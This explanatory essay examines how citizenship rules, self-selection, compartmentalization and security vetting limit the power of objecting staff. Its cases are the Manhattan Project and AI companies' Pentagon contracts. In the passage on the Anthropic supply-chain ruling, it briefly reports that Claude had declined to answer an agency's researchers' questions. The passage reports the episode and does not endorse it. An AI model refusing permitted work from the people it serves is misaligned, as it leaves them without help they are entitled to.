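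Other refugees came with the British mission, whose members normally had to be British subjects. Officials in London rushed the naturalization of the Austrian-born physicist Otto Frisch so that he could go. The Americans relied on British vetting for these recruits, and so admitted the spy Klaus Fuchs, a naturalized refugee from Germany. Joseph Rotblat, a Pole, refused to change his nationality and received a waiver. Strict enforcement of the nationality rule would have excluded him but not Fuchs. Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning that Germany had no serious bomb program, and became the best-known scientist to quit the project on grounds of conscience.

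### What a citizenship rule does to a refusal

Rotblat's case suggests that excluding foreigners also excludes objectors. Immigrants were also prominent in the protests of 1945. Szilard organized his petition, and the German-born James Franck chaired a committee that opposed a surprise atomic attack on Japan. But Edward Teller, who was Hungarian like Szilard, spent years campaigning for the hydrogen bomb. Today, an engineer on an H-1B work visa who loses her job generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change her status or leave the country, which should make her less likely than a citizen to join a protest. It is not known whether noncitizens are, on balance, more likely than citizens to refuse work they object to.

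A citizenship rule also reduces the number of possible replacements, and the size of this effect depends on how much of the talent a project already employs. Suppose that *N* people can do the work, *M* of them are on the project, and the employer can recruit a fraction *q* of the others before its deadline, provided they are willing. If a share *a* of both staff and outsiders refuse, the project is left short when

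*aM* > *q*(*N* − *M*)(1 − *a*).

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people have the skills, half of them are citizens, the project needs 400 people, and the employer can recruit one in five willing outsiders in time.

| | Anyone may join | Citizens only |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people | 1,000 | 500 |
| Staff | 400 | 400 |
| Qualified outsiders | 600 | 100 |
| Share of staff who must refuse to leave a gap | more than 23% | more than 5% |

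If citizens and noncitizens object at equal rates, the rule doesn't change the average number of objectors on the staff, but it makes them harder to replace. Now suppose noncitizens object three times as often, 30 percent against 10 percent. With open hiring and a half-foreign staff, 80 people refuse and the employer finds 96 replacements, more than enough to fill their posts. With citizens only, 40 people refuse, but the employer finds 18 replacements and 22 posts stay empty, so the refusal does more damage even though half as many people take part.

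The advantage shrinks when the project is small compared with the talent available. If the project needed only 40 people, about 70 percent of a citizens-only staff would have to refuse before the employer ran short, compared with 83 percent under open hiring. The advantage could also disappear in an emergency if the government waived the citizenship rule. In the citizens-only case with 40 refusals, a waiver would open the project to 500 noncitizens, of whom 350 would be willing and 70 available in time. That would be more than enough to fill the 22 empty posts if the government skipped or shortened their vetting.

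## How defense units at technology firms fill with willing engineers

Citizenship rules limit who may hold a clearance, but an eligible engineer must also consent to a background investigation and wait months for a decision. If she objects to military work, she can decline and stay in her present job. Through this self-selection, a company can end up with a cleared unit in which hardly anyone objects to the work, even if most of the company's engineers do. Managers don't have to ask about anyone's politics or turn anyone away.

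### The arithmetic of a willing minority

A hypothetical firm has 2,000 engineers, 70 percent of whom object to military work. The other 600 are willing, so a defense unit of 60 would have ten willing engineers for every place. Even if only one in five of them would put up with the paperwork and the wait for clearance, 120 would apply. If managers instead chose the 60 at random from all 2,000, about 42 would be objectors, and the unit could hardly function without them.

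In general, if *N* people could do the job and a share *a* of them object, the firm can fill *n* places as long as

(1 − *a*)*N* ≥ *n*.

If a unit has *n* places and *N* candidates, objectors can leave a place empty only if they make up more than 1 − *n*/*N* of the candidates. With 60 places and 2,000 candidates, that means more than 97 percent, so a large majority can refuse and the unit can still fill every place. The required share falls when fewer people can do the job.

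| Who can do the job | Candidates | Places | Willing, if 70% object | Share who must object to leave a place empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any engineer | 2,000 | 60 | 600 | more than 97% |
| Citizens only | 1,000 | 60 | 300 | more than 94% |
| Citizens with relevant experience | 250 | 60 | 75 | more than 76% |
| A few specialists | 10 | 4 | 3 | more than 60% |

Suppose only ten people at the firm know how to run its largest AI model on machines cut off from the internet, and the unit needs four of them. If each has a 30 percent chance of being willing and decides independently, the firm will find four only about 35 percent of the time. Until it trains or hires others, these few specialists may be able to block the work by refusing, even though 1,400 objecting colleagues could not.

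Objectors outside the unit also have leverage if the unit can't work without them. The 60 may depend on data centers, software or new model versions that the other 1,940 maintain.

### Project Maven and the return to defense work

Google's staff won a dispute of this kind in 2018. The company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage to help choose targets. Thousands of employees signed a petition and several resigned (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Management resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract. Google also published a set of AI principles, in which it pledged to stay out of weapons work and of surveillance that breaches international norms.

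Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that nine engineers in Google's cloud division had refused to build an "air gap," a security feature that physically separates a customer's computers from other networks. Google needed it to compete for sensitive military contracts, but managers postponed it. The engineers had leverage because a defense team would have had to use the shared cloud infrastructure they built.

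These victories didn't keep AI out of targeting. Other contractors continued the Maven work, and a Palantir system still called Maven helps military personnel identify potential targets, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Google returned to defense work in stages. In 2022 it set up Google Public Sector, a subsidiary for government customers, and it later sold its own air-gapped cloud. Amazon and Microsoft already ran separate clouds for classified data. Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022, according to The Next Web. In February 2025 it dropped the weapons and surveillance pledge, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership." That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a service built on Google's Gemini AI models.

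A company with a separate public-sector unit can recruit people for government work from the start, so it doesn't have to persuade engineers who joined to improve a search engine to switch. Employees outside the unit who object to military work also don't have to refuse it, because they aren't assigned any.

Organizing also became harder. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that the company afterwards shut down its internal social network and many mailing lists. She also thinks layoffs across the industry have weakened workers' bargaining power. In April 2024 Google fired 50 employees after protests over its ties to the Israeli government, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*. Chief executive Sundar Pichai then told staff that Google "is a business" and no place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics."

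Some firms select for willingness when they hire. Palantir, whose early investors included the CIA's venture fund, and the weapons maker Anduril both present military work as their purpose, so few people who object to it apply. In 2025, Anduril ran a recruiting campaign under the slogan "Don't Work at Anduril," which used the job's unsuitability for many engineers as a selling point. Staff at these firms may still object to other things, as Palantir employees did when they protested against its work for the immigration authorities during the first Trump administration.

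Some executives also self-select into military work. In June 2025 the Army Reserve created Detachment 201, a unit for senior technologists, and commissioned four of them as lieutenant colonels: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. They are part-time advisers and too few to staff a weapons program, but all four volunteered, and three were senior executives at companies whose engineers might be asked to do military work.

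### One company replaces another

In early 2026 a whole company refused the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic, whose Claude models were already in military use, wanted two exceptions to the rule that the Pentagon could use them for any lawful purpose. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic identified them as the mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would keep its products out of defense contracts. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

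OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. A State Department official described the terms, which xAI had also accepted, as the "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected," according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that by 1 May the Pentagon had named eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks. Just as a willing minority of engineers is enough to staff a defense unit, the Pentagon needs only a few good suppliers, however many others refuse.

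Staff at Google and OpenAI had tried to prevent this with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided," which urged their leaders to stand together and refuse the uses Anthropic had refused. Nearly 900 people signed, according to Fortune (2026). The letter addressed the right problem, since one company's refusal achieves little if its competitors take the contract. But xAI had already agreed to supply its Grok model for classified systems, so the Pentagon would have had a supplier even if Google and OpenAI had both refused. At least one senior OpenAI employee, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics, resigned over the deal.

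Anthropic sued over the designation. In August, a California court ruled that a designation under one statute was invalid and was unconstitutional retaliation. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation under another statute by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on two incidents: at one agency, Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers, and Anthropic had claimed that a possible operation would breach its terms of use. The majority didn't require malicious intent. The government was still opposing a rehearing in mid-November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

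The ruling also bears on how much the military depends on a developer's staff. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory update it. If that power makes a company a risk, a credible threat by its researchers to withhold updates might too. A company that wants defense contracts would then have a reason to rely less on people who might refuse.

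### What Google's employees asked for

On 27 April 2026, while Google was negotiating to put Gemini on classified networks, more than 600 employees sent chief executive Sundar Pichai a letter urging him to reject all classified work. Many of them worked at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. They wanted a complete refusal because they would have no way to check on a partial one. *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*, in News India Times, quotes the letter's warning that otherwise harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them." More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed the letter, according to AFP (2026).

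Google signed the deal at four o'clock that afternoon, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). In a memo, management told staff that the company "proudly" works with the military and would keep doing so. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, also defended the deal.

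Google's agreement with the Pentagon allows "any lawful government purpose." It includes a statement that Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Fortune that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, read the contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block lawful uses. He considered OpenAI's terms stricter, but cautioned that OpenAI had published less of its contract.

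One DeepMind researcher estimated that about 1,000 people had signed by early May. That is less than one percent of Google's workforce, but the count doesn't measure how many employees objected. The researcher also said many colleagues still didn't know about the deal because management had never clearly announced it.

The signatories' best leverage was probably their work on Gemini itself. Uncleared researchers build and improve the model that the Pentagon uses, and many staff at DeepMind's London headquarters are presumably not eligible for an American clearance. But Google was providing access to a general-purpose model, and improving it is the same work whether the user is a student or a targeting officer, so a DeepMind researcher can't refuse the military part without refusing the rest. Maven, by contrast, was a separate project that staff could demand Google give up.

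A strike on all Gemini work would also take effect slowly, because the military could keep using the version it had and would notice the loss only as rival models improved. For the strike to hurt, enough of the core researchers would have to stay out for months, which would greatly harm Google's ordinary business. That would put far more pressure on management than a petition, but it would also be far harder on the strikers.

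Objectors have mostly left. Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, spent two months trying to prevent the deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes lobbying the senior scientist Jeff Dean over lunch and drafting a framework for government contracts that, by his account, nobody evaluated. He resigned in June. Collins (2026) reports in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* that a Google director also resigned that month and called the decision "unavoidable." The researchers Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori followed in October.

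Liguori's case shows how little the military loses when one engineer leaves. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she was an Italian living in London who had joined DeepMind to work on routing power through the electrical grid. The day after Google announced the deal, she went on a combination of sick leave and holiday. Her absence may have slowed her own projects, but nothing suggests that the Pentagon was waiting for them. She told the BBC that colleagues were "scared of retaliation." Google replied that it has safe channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation.

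Resignations draw public attention, but they also continue the self-selection. If 400 of the 1,400 objectors in the hypothetical firm resign and all 600 willing engineers stay, objectors fall from 70 to 62.5 percent of the staff. Those who leave probably include the people most prepared to act.

### Cleared insiders as a safeguard

Objectors arguably have reason to seek clearances rather than avoid them. Uncleared staff can't see how the military uses a model on a classified network, so only people with clearances can notice misuse. They can also change their minds, as Daniel Ellsberg did about the Vietnam War.

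OpenAI presents cleared staff as a protection. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions. The company will run the models only in the cloud, with safety software that it controls. Cleared OpenAI engineers will help the government use them, with "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop."

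The phrase "in the loop" could mean reviewing every sensitive use or giving occasional advice. In its account, OpenAI does not say how many researchers would be involved or what they may see, and it mentions no power for them to stop an operation. The company can terminate the contract if the government violates it, but management makes that decision. TechRadar reports that chief executive Sam Altman told employees the Pentagon had said OpenAI does not "get to make operational decisions." Anthropic, despite its dispute with the Pentagon, has also said it should have no part in such decisions.

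Self-selection further weakens the safeguard, since people who volunteer for the work are likely to tolerate more than their colleagues would. But it takes far fewer people to raise an alarm than to impose a veto. Suppose each member of the 60-person unit has only a 5 percent chance of objecting to a particular misuse strongly enough to report it. If all 60 see it and decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is

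1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 0.95.

If need-to-know rules restrict the information to six people, the chance falls to about 26 percent. Both figures are probably too high, because people who work closely together influence one another and may each wait for someone else to speak.

A researcher who raises an alarm also needs someone with the authority to act on it. If she is cleared for a secret operation, she can't describe it to uncleared colleagues, so she can't ask them to join her in refusing. Her managers can replace her with someone willing to do the work, or they can take her side and end the contract, in which case the Pentagon can turn to another supplier.

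Even so, a few skeptics in the right posts could make a large difference. If three of the six people who see the misuse had an even chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would rise from 26 to about 89 percent. Getting such people to apply is difficult, since each would have to help run a system she distrusts until she found out whether her doubts were justified.

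## How the Manhattan Project divided knowledge among its staff

General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, restricted what its staff could learn and whom they could tell. His methods became a model for secret programs in the Cold War.

### The system Groves built

*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb before August 1945, and cites a once-secret personnel report that gives a peak of 125,310 employees in 1944. Groves put the main sites far apart. Workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium, those at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium, and the scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapon. The physicists who had developed the reactors worked in Chicago, at a laboratory with the cover name Metallurgical Laboratory.

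Groves organized the work itself around the need-to-know rule. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, the rules called for small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. Managers cut up plant blueprints so that no single set would reveal much about the whole. They also had equipment made in one place and assembled in another.

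Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security." He also thought it made people more efficient, since it kept them working at their own jobs rather than satisfying their curiosity. He did not cite preventing a refusal as a reason.

Vannevar Bush, who headed the civilian agency that ran uranium research before the Army took over, came closer to treating secrecy as a way to control scientists. In early 1942 the Navy would not clear the physicist Arthur Compton because he had signed political petitions. Wellerstein recounts in *Documents from Restricted Data* that Bush overruled the Navy, reasoning that a scientist who might be a security risk was safer inside the project, under a secrecy oath and observation, than outside it. Bush added that if a bomb came within reach, it might be wise to take in "practically every physicist in the country" who knew the subject.

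Badge colors showed how much each worker was allowed to know. Senior scientists and engineers wore white badges and generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb, while construction workers and junior technical staff wore red or blue, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). From December 1943, censors at Los Alamos read all personal mail, and security staff monitored some long-distance calls. Residents could leave the area only in an emergency until the autumn of 1944, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*.

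John Lansdale, a lawyer turned Army officer, ran a counterintelligence group inside the Pentagon under a cover name. The group was formally part of Army intelligence but in practice answered to Groves. When the War Department decided to hand counterintelligence work to regional commands at the start of 1944, Groves moved the group into his own organization and brought Lansdale into his Washington office. Agents worked from 11 branch offices, took undercover posts in laboratories and plants, and posed as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers. They also guarded leading scientists. One security officer proposed that the bodyguards of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, also monitor him.

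These agents could make dissent risky. After they identified suspected spies at the Berkeley Radiation Laboratory, the laboratory dismissed the men, and the Army drafted those it could and assigned them to harmless posts where it could watch them. Although the men were suspected of espionage rather than dissent, any scientist of draft age who relied on a deferment had reason to fear losing his job.

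### An operator, a physicist and a group leader

Gladys Owens, one of the women who operated the controls of the electromagnetic uranium plant at Oak Ridge, returned in 2004 and told the plant's historian, Ray Smith, that she had never known what she was doing. She asked him to show her. The National Counterintelligence Center reports that officials gave workers at this plant a plausible but false account of the process and its product. Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data estimates that the vast majority of people at Oak Ridge had no idea what they were working on.

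Workers who didn't know they were helping to build a bomb left in great numbers without disrupting the project. On the Hanford construction site, turnover averaged 20 percent a month, and three people resigned for every one the managers discharged. Those who resigned mostly cited illness, a move, another job, or poor working and living conditions. The reasons in the personnel report add up to 100 percent and don't include objecting to the bomb, which workers couldn't refuse to build without knowing about it.

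Physicists in Chicago knew that the goal was a bomb and how a reactor made plutonium for it, but they were supposed to learn little about the weapon's design or when it would be ready. In June 1943 Groves, Oppenheimer and Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, agreed that Chicago and Los Alamos would exchange only information that helped the work at both. They named the people who could take part in the exchange and excluded certain information about production reactors, weapons and timetables.

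Even so, a well-informed physicist could work out a good deal. Howard Gest, a young chemist at Oak Ridge in 1945 who later studied the archives, gives an example in his memoir, *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. When officials suddenly banned telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos, Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory, concluded that a test must be near.

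A group leader at Los Alamos knew far more, partly because scientists had bargained for it. Groves had planned to run Los Alamos as a military laboratory with the scientists in uniform. Many of those Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected so strongly that Groves gave up the plan, though he reserved the right to return to it. Their objection worked because they made it before they joined and Oppenheimer could not easily find others. Oppenheimer then accepted tight controls on contact with the outside world in return for free discussion within the laboratory.

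He set out the terms in a memo of 21 June 1943. Staff could read a document if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily, a looser test than Groves's rule that the information be necessary. Group leaders could give a colleague access to specific information, and division leaders could give any properly cleared person general access. The memo set no rules for conversation, but in it he urged staff to think before they spoke.

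Los Alamos held a weekly colloquium on its technical problems. Groves complained that it covered too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at Chicago and Oak Ridge, although Los Alamos needed this information.

The scientists kept their internal discussions open mainly because they thought secrecy was slowing the work. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, complaining that the policy was like working "with three hands tied behind your back." Szilard later told Congress that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by 18 months. That figure is hard to test, and Szilard was among the policy's fiercest critics. James Franck, a Nobel laureate at Chicago, conceded after the war that the Army had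 been right to insist on secrecy, but said the secrecy had wasted talent and time.

### Rotblat, the Franck Report and the Chicago poll

In *Rotblat Account*, Joseph Rotblat recalled that his doubts began in March 1944, when Groves said over dinner at Los Alamos that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year, once he knew that Germany was not building a bomb, Rotblat asked to leave.

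The laboratory's intelligence chief responded with a thick file of accusations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat had broken a rule by meeting an acquaintance in Santa Fe, but the agents had invented conversations and given dates that he could easily disprove. The chief admitted that the file was worthless and let Rotblat go on condition that he tell nobody why. Rotblat said he was leaving because he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland.

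In *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, Holdren called Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. In Granovetter's threshold model, people act once a certain number of others have. Rotblat's threshold was 0, but a colleague with a threshold of 1 could not have known why he had left. Silence only partly explains why nobody followed. Rotblat judged that most of his colleagues had no moral scruples about the work. Among those who had scruples, many wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some thought it would save American lives, and others feared for their careers.

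The next protest came from Chicago, where the laboratory had finished its main tasks and some scientists were thinking about what would follow. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson, recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Compton reported this to his laboratory, and a group of scientists under Franck began writing a response, which they finished on 11 June.

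The Franck Report argued that the first atomic bombs might not break Japan's will, since ordinary bombing would already have burned down most of its major cities. It also argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed to prevent a nuclear arms race. The report proposed first showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It said the United States might later use the bomb against Japan if the United Nations and the American public agreed.

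*Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (von Hippel and Yoshida, 2016) describes how this protest did reach Stimson. Compton sent him the report on 12 June, and Stimson consulted a scientific panel made up of Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. Four days later the panel replied that it could "see no acceptable alternative to direct military use." Von Hippel and Yoshida point out that the panel had considered a different question from the Franck group's, namely whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender. The Franck group wanted to impress the Allies for the sake of arms control after the war.

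In July Compton had the chemist Farrington Daniels poll the Chicago scientists. Daniels counted 150 ballots, from about two-thirds of the academic staff, not including two units he left out (*Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels 1945).

| Preferred course | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
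| Give a demonstration in America with Japanese observers, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Both sides could claim that the result supported them. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy for the project's plants, added the first two rows and concluded that 61 percent favored using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. A magazine later added the second and third rows to show that 72 percent wanted a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender. The two readings differ because "military demonstration" could have meant an attack on a real target. Many scientists objected to using the bomb without warning, but few objected to any use, since 87 percent chose a course that allowed its full use if Japan refused to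 surrender.

The poll also shows how an employer can learn what its staff think without revealing their views to one another. Section chiefs showed the questions to people individually, and each voter put a number in an envelope. Daniels had every copy of the questions returned and destroyed. He sent the totals to Compton, and nothing in his memo suggests that he shared them with the voters.

### How officials stopped the Szilard petition

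Szilard had meanwhile drafted a petition to President Truman. His first version opposed any use of the bomb, but he softened it to win support. The final text, dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. The signers did not threaten to stop work.

Gest examined the originals and counted 67 signatures from Chicago on the final text. At least 67 people at Oak Ridge, including Gest himself, signed a separate version that called for a demonstration, and 18 more signed a version dated 13 July. That makes about 150 people, roughly 0.1 percent of the project's peak workforce. Support was far greater among people who knew what they were building. Daniels's turnout figure implies about 225 eligible voters. If all the Chicago signers were in that group, about three in ten of its members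 signed.

The physicist Eugene Wigner carried the petition to Oak Ridge, where it spread quickly until the military halted it. The authorities argued that it implied the project had a usable weapon, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Security rules could stop a petition from circulating even among people who already knew about the bomb.

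Szilard's petition never circulated at Los Alamos. Szilard had asked Edward Teller to help, but Teller wrote back on 2 July that he did not feel entitled to object to how the military used the weapon. He wrote that "actual combat use might even be the best thing" for making the public understand that another war would be fatal. Teller had sent Oppenheimer a copy of the letter, so it may not show his full opinion. Teller later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating the petition and that he was ashamed of having given in. Gest found no support for the story that Oppenheimer formally banned the petition.

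Colleagues persuaded Szilard to send the signatures through official channels. He gave them to Compton on 19 July, and Compton passed them to Nichols, who forwarded them to Groves on 25 July. Nichols recommended sending them on to the president with comments, because this would help confine the scientists' political activity to "proper channels." Groves's office delivered the papers to Stimson's office on 1 August, five days before the attack on Hiroshima, and Stimson's staff filed them. Truman was still abroad, and Stimson was probably back in Washington, although some accounts place him in Europe.

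In a May 1946 memo, the War Department explained that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that the scientists had been able to express their views through the scientific panel. But the panel's four members had rejected the Franck group's proposal, so the petitioners' views had to go through people who disagreed with them.

After the bombings, Szilard tried to publish the petition, and Groves had it classified as Secret. When Szilard asked why, an officer guessed in a letter that readers might conclude there had been dissension within the project. The government did not declassify the petition until 1958. Gest found no evidence that Szilard ever knew how many people at Oak Ridge had signed.

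The effect of signing on people's careers is less clear. According to the museum, few signers continued in weapons work, because many could not get a clearance and others still objected to the work. But the museum cites no figures, and many wartime scientists returned to universities whether they had signed or not. Signing did not rule out a senior post, since Wigner became research director of the Oak Ridge laboratory in 1946. Gest went back to microbiology with a certificate in which Stimson thanked him for work "essential to the production of the Atomic Bomb."

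Groves looked for evidence against Szilard, and wrote to Winston Churchill's scientific adviser to find out whether Szilard had given secrets to the British, but got nothing he could use. Szilard turned to biology after the war. Oppenheimer, who had discouraged the petition, lost his clearance in a 1954 hearing.

### What secrecy did and did not prevent

Compartmentalization most weakened the second of the five conditions for a veto, that staff know what they are building. Most of the half million workers did not know, so they had nothing definite to object to. For the small group who did know, it mainly weakened the third condition, that objectors can find one another. The ban on telephone calls, the censored mail and the halted petition separated Chicago's dissenters from Los Alamos, where the remaining work on the bomb was being done.

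Scientists at Los Alamos knew about the weapon and could discuss it with one another, so secrecy does not explain why there was so little dissent there. Only Rotblat left over the weapon. At least one of the scientists, the chemist Lilli Hornig, heard about the petition. She thought it was a good idea but believed that the military had already decided. Most of her colleagues had their own reasons to continue, and they trusted Oppenheimer.

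The petition also came too late. By the time Szilard finished the final text, the Army had already tested a bomb in the New Mexico desert. If all 67 Chicago signers had resigned that day, the attack on Hiroshima would almost certainly have gone ahead, because their part of the work was done. According to *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995), Groves understood that the scientists' contribution was crucial but only one of many that the project needed. Szilard had not expected the petition to change events, but he wanted the scientists to put their objections on record.

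Accounts of the project can also exaggerate how much Groves kept secret. An Oak Ridge newspaper claimed on 9 August 1945 that only a few top scientists, engineers and officers had known what was going on. Gest, whose group had prepared radioactive barium for weapons tests at Los Alamos, dismissed this as "ridiculous mythology." The statement he signed in July referred openly to the power of "the weapon being developed on this Project."

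Information also leaked from the project throughout the war. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* cites the Army's history of the project, which records more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorized people, about 100 suspected cases of espionage and 200 of sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have come from carelessness. Several Southern clergymen alarmed investigators by preaching about the energy in uranium-235, which they had read about in a Bible college's pamphlet. At Los Alamos, night patrols collected about 30 unsecured documents a week. The spies Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed on far more valuable information from there.

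Despite these failures, the system may have been better at detecting collective dissent than spying. A spy needs only access to secrets and one person to give them to, so he can keep quiet among his colleagues, while someone organizing a refusal has to approach dozens of them, any of whom may report her. Groves's agents missed Fuchs and Hall during the war but had Szilard's petition within days.

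### The campaign against the May-Johnson bill

The scientists were much more successful once they could speak in public. In October 1945 Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department had helped draft. The bill would have created a powerful atomic energy commission, allowed military officers to serve on it, and imposed heavy penalties for security breaches. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence supported the bill at first, but many younger scientists feared that it would make wartime secrecy permanent.

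Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed associations, joined them in a national federation, and lobbied Congress and the press against the May-Johnson bill. Szilard helped lead the effort, and Condon advised the Senate committee that drafted a rival bill. The May-Johnson bill stalled, and in August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put a civilian commission in charge of atomic energy.

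The end of secrecy is only one possible reason the campaign succeeded when many of the same people had failed to stop the bomb's use a year earlier. The war was also over, Hiroshima had made the scientists famous, and they were now asking for less. Their new campaign was about who would control atomic energy, and the country went on building bombs under civilian control. The act even kept many of Groves's restrictions. It created a special category of secret nuclear information and required the FBI to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of anyone who was to have access to it.

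## Continuous monitoring of cleared staff and what AI changes

A background investigation covers a person's life only up to the day officials finish it. For decades the American government therefore repeated the investigation, every ten years for staff with a Secret clearance and every five for those with Top Secret, according to MeriTalk. If an engineer fell into debt soon after her last check, security officials might not learn of it for years unless she or someone else reported it. Automated record checks have now replaced nearly all of these repeat investigations. AI could take monitoring much further by making it practical to read everything staff write at work.

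### From periodic reinvestigation to continuous vetting

The change is part of Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of federal vetting that began in 2018. The automated checks, known as continuous vetting, draw on criminal, terrorism and financial databases and on public records, according to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*. The first version covered only crime and terrorism, and DCSA later added suspicious financial activity and foreign travel.

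Suppose the missile-guidance engineer is arrested for drunk driving. William Lietzau, then DCSA's director, told reporters that such a charge would "come in the next day" (Stars and Stripes, 2021). DCSA staff first assess whether the alert is valid and worth pursuing. If it is, investigators gather the facts, and adjudicators decide whether she keeps her clearance. The agency may also work with her to resolve the problem before it gets worse.

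People make these decisions, but DCSA is trying to give AI some of the smaller steps in its background checks. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who wants AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then "bring that up to a human."

Contractors' staff must still update their security questionnaire periodically, and since May 2026 the interval has been five years for every level of clearance, according to *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Smith, 2026). Engineers with a Secret clearance therefore have to update it twice as often as they did under the old ten-year cycle, although a full investigation no longer follows automatically.

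*Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) puts the number of enrolled contractor employees at about 948,000, while ClearanceJobs gave 984,000. One source probably transposed the digits, but the difference hardly changes the estimated total of just under four million people.

GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025) cites official statements that the entire national security workforce is enrolled in continuous vetting. Enrollment is incomplete among people in "nonsensitive public trust" positions, where misconduct could damage the public's trust in the government but would not affect national security. The Performance Accountability Council reports that 54 percent of them were enrolled by mid-2026, up from 35 percent a quarter earlier. In 2025, DCSA's director also confirmed to GAO that some enrolled people in these positions were not yet being vetted continuously.

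### More alerts, few measures of success

Czyz told Congress that the number of continuous vetting alerts needing review had more than tripled, from roughly 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 between April and June 2025. The Department of Homeland Security alone reported more than 500,000 alerts in one recent quarter, so it presumably counts them more broadly. It rated 92 percent of its alerts low-risk, 6 percent medium-risk and 2 percent, or about 10,000, high-risk. The department took 13 days on average to review an alert.

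Some alerts need further investigation, and the backlog of these cases grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. The council warns that DCSA's growing caseload could slow its other investigations. Closer monitoring of current staff could therefore make it harder to clear replacements for people who quit.

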